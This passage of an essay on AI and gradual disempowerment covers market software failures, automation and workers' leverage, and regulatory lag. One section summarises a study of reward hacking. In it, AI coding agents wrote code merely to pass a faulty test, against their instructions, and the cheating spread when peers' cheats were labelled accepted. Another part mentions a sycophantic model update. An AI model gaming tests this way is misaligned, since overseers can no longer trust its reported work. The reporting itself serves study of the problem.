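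By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many firms had switched off their trading systems because the prices looked wrong, which left hardly any real buyers or sellers. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% at its lowest point, then regained most of the loss within the hour. Exchanges then cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and people still disagree about it, partly because a London trader later admitted to placing fake orders on the same market that day.

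Exchanges responded within weeks with a rule that paused trading in any major share that moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced this rule with price bands that block trades at extreme prices. But on 24 August 2015, the new rules caused nearly 1,300 pauses. Funds that hold many shares became hard to price because trading in some of those shares had stopped.

A faulty software update nearly destroyed Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. An engineer had missed one of the firm's eight order-handling servers when installing the new software. The software reused an old on-off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, it had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without testing the result.

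When the market opened, the eighth server therefore began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. Before trading began, its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these had not been set up as alarms and nobody acted on them.

The engineers then followed normal practice and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working. This made things worse, because those servers also still contained Power Peg and began to make the same mistake.

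Investors rescued Knight with $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the following year. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards, such as an overall limit that would have stopped the orders. In 2014 the commission adopted stricter rules on testing and backup systems for exchanges and other central parts of the market.

The security software company CrowdStrike caused the widest failure of the three. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers a small file describing suspicious behaviour for its software to detect. The file referred to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Several earlier files of the same type had worked because they never used the twenty-first. This one did, and the software tried to read a part of the computer's memory that it should not have accessed.

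CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of Windows, so the mistake crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the file had disabled about 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers but included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Technicians often had to repair machines by hand, one at a time. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

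CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages and let customers wait before installing it. It had not done this for the small files, presumably because they seemed harmless and customers needed them quickly. It now releases these in stages too, checks the number of inputs, and gives customers more control over when they receive them. Microsoft began working to let security products run outside the core of Windows.

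This failure shows a risk in Drexler's proposal. He favours central development that learns from many deployed systems and sends improvements back to all of them, as makers of self-driving cars do. The same arrangement can also send a mistake to every system at once. Staged releases reduce the danger, but only for faults that show up before the last stage.

### Well-behaved parts and a badly behaved whole

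Testing each part more carefully would have helped CrowdStrike, but it is less effective against faults that arise only when parts are combined.

In 2011, for example, two booksellers on Amazon set the price of a textbook on fly genetics automatically. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, so that it was always slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times the first one's price, presumably because it didn't own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each rule made sense. But after both had run, each price was

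0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

times what it had been. At one round a day, a price of $100 passes $23 million in about 52 days. The book did in fact reach $23.7 million before someone noticed. No test of either rule alone would have found the problem, because it depended on the product of the two numbers being greater than one.

Teams of AI agents can also go wrong by learning from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments at Harvard Business School. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They were told to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and not to get round the tests. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the answer the test expected.

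Vaid registered the design of each experiment in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent again in each round. The agents ran on six commercial models, but about 80% used GPT-5.6 Luna.

When these Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

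When the record contained a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. Vaid suggests that the label acts as permission, and that the cheat also shows agents a method that works, which they can still learn from a rejected example.

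Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat that had no label, 20% of the other agents went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

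These experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Real projects usually have some tests that honest work can pass. Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But a company that tested a Luna agent alone would have expected about one cheat in 14 attempts, and could then have put that agent into a team where nearly every member cheated. This is a good reason to test agents in the groups they will work in.

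Some results are encouraging for correction. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The models themselves had not changed, so a fresh start mostly removed the habit. A fresh start might not remove it if developers had meanwhile trained a new model on the accepted code. Vaid leaves this question open.

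### When people can still undo a change

Modular software is easier to correct if people can replace a faulty part with something that works without changing anything else. Whether they can do this depends more on what surrounds the part than on its size.

Replacing a part does not undo what it has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to recover. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company began restoring the previous version three days later. This fixed the model, but it could not undo the effects of the advice people had received in the meantime. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it at all, because other people have their own copies.

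Sometimes people decide whether an action can be reversed. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the flash crash, so many investors got their money back. They cancelled very few of Knight's trades, and the firm had to bear the loss. The difference came from the exchanges' decisions, not from the computers. Similarly, the payments agent described earlier is easier to correct because somebody decided that each payment should wait a day.

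Knight's attempt to go back also shows that keeping an earlier version helps only if that version still works in present conditions. The software its engineers restored had been harmless the day before, because no orders used the old setting then. Similarly, an airline that replaces its booking agent with last year's model may find that other agents now send requests the old model can't handle.

Gradual change leads to lock-in when many systems come to depend on the same part. Suppose each system that uses a part has an independent 99% chance of working with its replacement. If ten systems use the part, the chance that they all work on the first day is about 90%. If 200 do, it is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). The part can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because each new connection is useful but makes the part slightly harder to remove.

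Organisations can often replace an old system one function at a time, running both versions until the new one has been shown to work. This is slower than TSB's single-weekend migration but much safer. It works best if the old system has clear internal boundaries, as Drexler recommends. A general model may have none that people can use. If it gives bad legal advice, its developer can't remove just the legal part, and retraining may change how the model behaves for customers who were satisfied with it.

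Businesses can keep their own boundaries around such a model, for example by storing records in a form another supplier's model can read and making sure some staff can still do the work. These precautions cost money and are easy to neglect while everything runs well, so it helps to test them. Netflix has for years used a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off some of its servers at random during working hours to check that its service keeps running. A hospital could run a similar test by managing its schedule for a day without its usual AI model. If the test failed, the hospital would learn this on a day it had chosen, while it could still switch the model back on.

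## Does automation remove the leverage people hold?

A hospital that has practised working without its AI can credibly threaten to drop the supplier. Workers can similarly threaten to stop working if their employers can't run without them. The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes that AI will remove this leverage from workers. Earlier machines took over a great deal of work, so there is some historical evidence on whether this will happen, and a little more from the American labour market of 2026.

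### Why firms and governments need workers

Workers can strike or leave for a competitor. They also spend their wages, and companies compete to make what they want to buy. Governments depend largely on taxes from their work, and employ some of them as clerks, police officers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and that labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. They also cite Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist who argued that governments' dependence on their citizens helped make states more responsive. A government that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

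People's leverage depends on what they can withhold, not on how well they live. In April 1919 about 8,000 telephone operators in New England, most of them young women on low pay, went on strike. Telephone service stopped in most of the region, and they won a raise within a week because nobody could run the telephones without them. Someone who lives on a generous allowance from a relative has nothing to withhold if the relative decides to pay less.

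A society could therefore grow richer while most of its members lost their leverage. Wage and employment figures are useful evidence about leverage, but they don't measure it directly.

### Bank tellers, telephone operators and horses

Cash machines are a well-known case of automation that left employment largely intact. The economist James Bessen found that the average number of tellers in an American city bank branch fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But the machines made branches cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of city branches by 43%. Together, these changes imply that about 93% of the original number of tellers remained (0.65 × 1.43). Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and accounts.

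Once customers could bank on their phones, they had less reason to visit a branch, and the number of tellers has fallen by more than a third since about 2010. An economist with data only up to 2010 would have concluded that automation had not harmed tellers.

Telephone operators fared worse. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American cities between 1920 and 1940, when telephone companies installed switches that let callers dial for themselves. After a city changed over, the number of young women who worked there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The next generation of young women found other work, such as secretarial or restaurant jobs. Women who had already been operators were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work ten years later. Growth in telephone use kept the national number of operators high until the middle of the century, but only a few thousand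 remain.

Telephone operators lost leverage well before the number of operator jobs fell. In April 1947, about 350,000 telephone workers went on strike across the country. There were more operators than in 1919, but machines now connected most local calls, which went through as usual. The strike lasted over a month, and the workers settled for much less than they had asked for. Automation was one reason, and another was that their union was a loose federation that struggled to stay together.

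The losses were much larger in farming. About 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Those workers or their children found work in factories, shops and offices. Tractors also gradually replaced farm horses between 1910 and 1960, but people had no other use for most of the horses.

Farm workers did better than horses because they could do many things that machines could not. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, point out that every past wave of automation left large areas of work that only people could do. Machines took over much physical labour in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and computers later took over much routine data processing. In earlier slides, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek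 and Stiglitz (2018) contrast two views of what comes next. One is that AI is the latest wave of automation and will create new jobs as it removes old ones. The other is that AI will replace people in thinking, the last thing they do better than machines, and that human labour will become redundant once AI has general ability.

The first few jobs that AI takes over would not prove the second view. People might keep work that is physical as well as mental until robots improve, along with work that customers want a person to do. But the second view does explain why past recoveries from automation are weak evidence about AI. Displaced farm workers could retrain for office jobs because tractors could not do those jobs. If AI can learn a new job faster than a person can, displaced workers will also have to compete with it in the jobs they retrain for.

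Some economists expect new work to keep appearing anyway. An essay from BBVA OpenMind describes a model in which too much automation makes labour cheap, which encourages innovators to look for new uses for it. Labour's share of income then returns to where it was. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that the United States could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. However, about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. New jobs would preserve people's leverage only if people did them better or more cheaply than AI, and neither source gives much reason to think they always will.

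### How leverage could last and then disappear

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, offers a simple model of how automation affects workers, in which the economy is a large number of tasks. Machines do a share b of the tasks, people do the rest, and every task is necessary. For example, a restaurant with ten times as many ovens but the same two waiters can't serve ten times as many dinners.

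The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. If it is 0.5, a task that becomes 10% more expensive relative to the others loses only about 5% of its use relative to them. Tasks with an elasticity below one are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

Suppose the economy has K units of machinery and L units of labour, and spreads each evenly over its own tasks. Each automated task then gets K/b units of machinery, and each human task gets L/(1 − b) units of labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of these amounts, a kind of average in which the smallest numbers count most:

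output = 1 ÷ (b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

In a competitive market, labour's share of income is

((1 − b)²/L) ÷ (b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

The table below uses 100 units of machinery and one of labour. Output and wages equal one when nothing is automated. The last column comes from halving L in the first formula.

| Tasks automated | Output | Labour's share | Wage | Output lost if half of workers strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
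| 0% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 4 | 99% | 4 | 50% |
| 90% | 55 | 55% | 31 | 36% |
| 95% | 87 | 22% | 19 | 18% |
| 99% | 101 | 1% | 1 | 1% |

Automating the first half of all tasks hardly changes labour's share of income, and wages roughly quadruple. Wages peak when machines do about 90% of the work. If automation advanced by one percentage point a year, workers would get richer for 90 years and then lose nearly all of the gain over the following nine years. A strike by half of them would be very damaging when wages peak, but barely noticeable by the end of those nine years.

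The reason is that human labour stops being scarce. At 90% automation, each human task gets ten units of labour and each automated task gets 111 units of machinery, so labour is the bottleneck and employers pay a lot for it. At 99%, the same workers share a tenth as many tasks. Each human task gets 100 units of labour, about as many as the units of machinery in each automated task, so a worker is worth no more than a machine. Automating more tasks would not raise output, because people already do them just as cheaply.

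Kulveit and colleagues similarly describe wages growing at first and collapsing before automation is complete. This pattern is a serious problem for anyone who hopes people will respond once they see their position getting worse. A worker at the peak would have the highest wages in history and little personal reason to complain. A society that became alarmed when labour's share had fallen to 55% would have nine years to act.

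This result assumes that the amount of machinery stays fixed, no new tasks appear, and workers move freely between tasks. The first assumption matters most. If there were 10,000 units of machinery instead of 100, labour would still receive about half of all income at 99% automation, because people would again be scarce compared with machines. To keep labour's share roughly constant when the number of human tasks falls to a tenth, the economy needs about a hundred times as much machinery.

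In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machinery accumulates and a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. Labour's share of income settles at about two thirds, even as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%. They add that labour's share can fall to zero if automation outpaces investment by enough. In the model, labour's share therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and a long period of rising wages is compatible with either result.

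The elasticity matters just as much. If it were 2 instead of 0.5, abundant machine work could easily make up for scarce human work, and labour's share would be only 9% with half of the tasks automated and 100 units of machinery. Workers would then lose their leverage early and get much more warning.

Jones and Tonetti think that tasks are strong complements, and that human "weak links" will hold back growth even after machines do most of the work. Their estimates, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), suggest that automation will speed up growth, but that output will be only 4% above its otherwise expected level by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. If they are right, people will probably remain indispensable for decades. But they fitted their model to past automation, so their estimates will be too low if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines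 did.

Dockworkers show how much leverage people can keep when their work is only partly automated. Shipping containers eliminated most dock jobs from the 1960s on, but unloading a ship still requires some workers. In October 2024, a strike by about 45,000 dockworkers closed the main ports on the American east and Gulf coasts. After three days, employers offered them a raise of about 62% over six years, and the contract the two sides agreed on the following January also limited automation.

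These workers could clearly still compel a correction, but they used their leverage mostly for themselves, as one would expect. It would be unwise to rely on a small group of indispensable workers to protect everyone else. Employers also have a strong reason to automate the jobs of workers who can close a port.

### What the figures for 2026 measure

American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is all income earned in the economy, including profits and rents. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half of it.

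This doesn't mean that pay fell. Corporate profits have been growing considerably faster than pay.

The figure also can't be compared with the 60% from Kulveit and colleagues, who use a different measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a third, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that labour's share on that measure was 52.9% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau later revised it to 52.8%.

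AI can't explain most of the decline in that series. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000, so it has fallen by 11 percentage points in about 26 years, and much of that fall happened before companies sold generative AI. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, the growing power of large firms and older kinds of automation, but they still disagree about how much each contributed.

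Labour's share of income has fallen faster recently, dropping 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, about as much as in two average years since 2000. These figures are noisy, so a single quarter proves little. AI could also reduce labour's share without replacing anybody. If a chip company makes enormous profits selling processors to AI laboratories, total income rises and labour's share of it falls, even if every worker is as hard to replace as before.

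The evidence on hiring bears more directly on leverage. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million, so the estimate counts 1.5 million as "missing". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

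A missing job here is one that the old trend would have produced, not one that somebody lost, so the number depends on the choice of trend. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, because the decline began in the spring of 2023, when few companies had done much with generative AI. More than a year later, AI still accounted for at most a few percent of work hours. AI seems unlikely to have caused the early part of the decline, though it may well have contributed since.

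The figures for entry-level workers are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at these workers was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the whole economy. This comparison rules out causes that affect all industries equally. It does not rule out the effect of unusually heavy hiring during the pandemic in some of the industries that use AI most, such as software.

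If AI reduces employment mainly by slowing hiring, people may be slow to respond. When a factory dismisses 500 workers, they are angry, know one another and can organise. If a hundred companies each hire five fewer graduates instead, the same amount of work is lost, but there is no obvious group to protest. Existing employees keep their jobs and much of their leverage, but fewer people learn the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related danger, in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon.

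Other workers may be gaining leverage. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, discusses another Burning Glass analysis, which suggests that this may be the best job market in years for people without a college degree. The task model would predict this for workers whose jobs AI can't yet do. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, argues that governments should use the gains from AI to keep everyone employed, for example in care and education, and not just send people money. He reasons that workers in a tight job market have more options and can demand better conditions. His argument concerns leverage as well as income, but workers have less bargaining power in jobs that exist because a government chooses to fund them than in jobs an employer can't do without.

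Productivity growth is a rough check on whether AI is already replacing people on a large scale. If it were, businesses should be producing much more per hour worked. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it converts the rise from the previous quarter, about 0.9%, to a yearly rate.

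These figures make it hard to argue that AI has already removed much of American workers' leverage, but they are less reassuring about the future. In the task model, labour's share is still 86% when machines do 80% of the work, so the share could be fairly close to a rapid decline without any sign of it in the data. It would help to have regular figures on which tasks employers could not get done if people refused to do them.

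### Oil states and Alaska's dividend

If wages do collapse, people will need some other income. Korinek and Stiglitz show that under plausible conditions a government could tax the gains from AI and compensate everyone who would otherwise lose, without distorting the economy. It is harder to say whether people who live on such payments could make the government continue them.

Oil-rich countries are the nearest thing to a test. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on "rentier states", whose governments are funded by income from oil or other resources and need little tax from their citizens. Kuwait, for example, charges its citizens no income tax and employs most working citizens in well-paid government jobs. Its elected parliament was long the most active in the Gulf, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their high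 standard of living but lost their main way of influencing the government.

One country is weak evidence, and researchers disagree about whether dependence on natural resources generally makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for differences in wealth. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they came to depend on resources. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appears only from the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If so, the effect depends on whether the oil income goes directly to the rulers. The income from AI could likewise go to a government, or to companies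 that the government has to tax.

Norway shows that oil does not have to end democracy. It found large amounts of oil in 1969, when it already had free elections, strong unions and a competent civil service. It put most of the money in a public fund and kept all three institutions. This is good evidence that institutions can survive a windfall if people build them first. But Norwegians still work, and their taxes still cover most of what the government spends, so Norway's experience is weak evidence about a government that doesn't need its citizens' work.

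The Gulf states aren't a full test of this either, because they need people to staff their armies and ministries, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. In Qatar, close to nine in ten residents are foreigners. The country could not function without them, yet until 2020 most of them needed their employer's permission to change jobs, and they had very little influence. As with slavery, being indispensable gave workers little leverage because they weren't free to leave.

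Alaska has had something closer to a universal payment since 1982, when it began paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund that holds part of its oil income. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor vetoed about half the money for it, so each recipient got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the law that set the dividend formula did not require the state to pay that amount. The governor became unpopular and dropped his re-election campaign. His successor promised to restore full payments, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula would have given.

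Alaskans could punish the politician who cut their dividend, but they could not reliably get the money back. They could afford the loss because most of them had jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would reverse the state's usual dependence on its citizens. If people lived on government payments, the state would gain leverage over them because it could threaten to cut the payments.

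### Pensioners and shareholders

Pensioners, who vote without working, are the most encouraging case. Since 2011 Britain has raised its state pension almost every year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%, and no large party has been eager to drop this expensive promise. American pensioners became much more active in politics after Social Security gave them a reason to be, and in 2005 George W. Bush failed to move part of the programme into private accounts even though his party controlled Congress. Evidently, people who live on public payments can defend them for decades by voting.

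They can do so only if the government they elect controls the money. After its debt crisis began in 2009, Greece depended on loans from other European governments and the International Monetary Fund. The lenders demanded lower spending, and Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions. In July 2015, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum, but within about a week their government accepted similar or harsher ones. Greek pensioners could still vote, but the people they elected could not give them what they wanted.

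If AI did most of the world's work and a few companies in the United States and China earned most of the income, many other countries could have little to tax. Voters in Portugal or Kenya could elect a government that promised generous payments, but it would struggle to fund them. The American and Chinese governments could raise the money more easily, although only Americans could vote for a party that promised to share it.

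Pensioners have political influence even though they don't work. But they rely on the support of people who do, so their influence doesn't show that votes would still count if nobody's work mattered, not even that of the police.

Ownership looks more secure than a yearly payment, because it is usually harder for a government to seize property than to cut a benefit. Shares also come with a vote at company meetings. But the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of household-owned shares, so ownership would protect most people only if governments spread it much more widely. Norway's sovereign wealth fund gives every citizen an indirect stake in thousands of companies, and it votes at their meetings. But citizens can't sell their stake or cast those votes, so their influence over the fund depends on their influence over the government that owns it.

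## Can institutions correct mistakes faster than AI changes?

Voters and shareholders who still have leverage over AI also have to use that leverage in time. A legislature may have the power to ban a dangerous product but pass the ban only after a newer product has replaced it. AI could therefore change faster than governments can respond, even if each change is small.

### How far the rules fall behind

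A simple model illustrates the problem. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every d months, and the rules in force reflect what lawmakers knew L months ago. AI has then outgrown its rules by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Lag (L) | Capability doubles every 12 months | Capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 |
| 24 months | 4 | 64 |
| 48 months | 16 | 4,096 |

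If rules lag AI by two years and AI's capability doubles every four months, AI will be 64 times as capable as the systems the lawmakers had in mind. The rules would be just as outdated if AI had stayed the same for two years and then improved 64-fold overnight.

Smooth growth has one advantage over a jump, because lawmakers can see the trend and write rules for where it leads. Institutions often fail to do this. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, points out that the International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that growth in solar power would level off or reverse, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

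METR currently estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later. METR estimates that task length doubled about every seven months during that period, which means it grew about 48-fold. At the current rate, it would grow about 860-fold in the same time. Lawmakers did update the draft during the negotiations. ChatGPT came out in that time, and they added rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission had left out.

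The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, which is a fair reason to wait. But the first of these duties will now begin more than six and a half years after the EU proposed the Act.

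The factors in the table look more precise than they are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's method on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The amount of change in a 64-fold increase therefore depends on where it starts. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time quite stable, but could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

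AI's performance on work inside companies also looks less dramatic than its benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own data on the length of tasks their AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If capability at real work doubles only once a year, it grows fourfold during a two-year lag.

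Some rules also stay useful longer than others. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That rule becomes less useful as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. A rule that makes drivers pay for the damage they cause still works when cars get faster. Lawmakers can therefore avoid much of the lag by regulating harms rather than capabilities, as long as somebody can see the harm and trace it to a product.

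How fast institutions need to act also depends on where the danger arises. A hospital regulator mainly has to keep up with the AI that hospitals use, and the share of American work hours involving generative AI hardly changed between January and August 2026. A regulator of AI laboratories has to keep up with what the newest model can do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could easily change it but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

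Leaded petrol is an example. American companies began selling it in 1923, and carmakers later designed engines that needed it. The United States began phasing it out in the 1970s and took until 1996 to finish. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The same example shows that an industry can be partly to blame for early ignorance about its product's risks. People knew in the 1920s that lead was poisonous, and five workers at a New Jersey refinery died in 1924 from making the additive. But there was little good evidence about the effects of small doses, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research.

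Gradual development eases the first half of the dilemma. If each version of a product differs only slightly from the last, people can use what they learned from the old version to judge the new one. This helps most with effects that appear quickly. If a law firm lets AI do the work of its juniors, it may take ten years to discover that it has no experienced lawyers to promote, even if the software changed only slightly with each update.

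Developing AI in small steps does little to solve the problem of dependence on AI, because dependence also grows in small steps. Small steps may even make it harder to intervene, since no single update looks important enough to justify a new law.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes an argument about timing that closely fits Collingridge's dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says that the 2023 calls to slow AI down made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

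Researchers plausibly learn more from models that can deceive people and break into computers. But next year's models will be more informative still, so somebody who always waited for better evidence would never slow down. Amodei also leads a company that grew enormously because nobody slowed down in 2023.

Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and more on decisions that people can easily reverse. Winter and Bullock similarly want governments to avoid detailed rules for now but to spend heavily on expertise, secure testing, access to information and flexible legal powers, all of which take years to build. To show the risk of guessing too early, they cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

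In the lag model, this approach shortens L without anyone having to know which rule they will need. Narayanan and Kapoor favour a related policy of resilience, which includes early warning systems and mandatory reporting of harm. Both seem sensible and cost little compared with what companies spend on AI, but a government that can act quickly may still choose not to.

### The slow correction of social media

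Narayanan and Kapoor are generally optimistic about regulation, but in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they discuss social media as a case that went badly. They treat the algorithms that choose what people see as a form of AI. They think the companies arguably paid too little attention to safety, that TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations, and that regulators were slow to act.

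They give two reasons why transport went better. Harm from a vehicle is easier to trace to the product, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Societies have also had over a century to work out what they expect of vehicles. In the early decades of the car, hardly anyone thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

Britain took years to pass and bring into force a law to protect children online. Instagram launched in October 2010. In November 2017, Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, died after viewing a large amount of material about self-harm on Instagram and other sites. The government published its plans for a law in April 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The act's main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, almost eight years after Molly's death and nearly 15 years after Instagram's launch.

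The product had changed a great deal by then. In 2016 Instagram began to rank posts by predicted interest instead of showing the newest first, and in 2020 it added a feed of short videos. Both changes were incremental, but a law written for the Instagram of 2010 would not have covered much of what worried parents in 2025.

Legislatures can move faster once they have decided to act. Australia's parliament voted in November 2024 to bar children under 16 from having social media accounts, and the ban took effect about a year later. Most of the delay in these cases came from noticing the problem and agreeing on its cause. A parliament that wanted to act in 2012 would hardly have known what to prohibit, so quicker drafting would have helped only a little.

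Disagreement can also persist after most politicians have decided what they think. In July 2024 the United States Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. AI companions seem likely to resemble social media, because their effects on a lonely person would appear slowly and be hard to separate from the effects of other causes.

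### Governments in 2026

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, is one of the better examples of correction. According to the European Commission, the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than a year after an international outcry over people using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. The harm was obvious, victims could often trace it to a particular tool, and few people were willing to defend it.

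Even this ban was slow when measured from the first harm. An app called DeepNude did the same thing in June 2019. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating, and the ban came seven and a half years later. The EU passed the ban in the same amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so the same legislators moved faster on a narrow, visible abuse than on a broad set of duties.

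The American government acted much faster in June, when it forced Anthropic to disable its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The order was an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic could be certain of complying only if it switched them off for everyone (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*).

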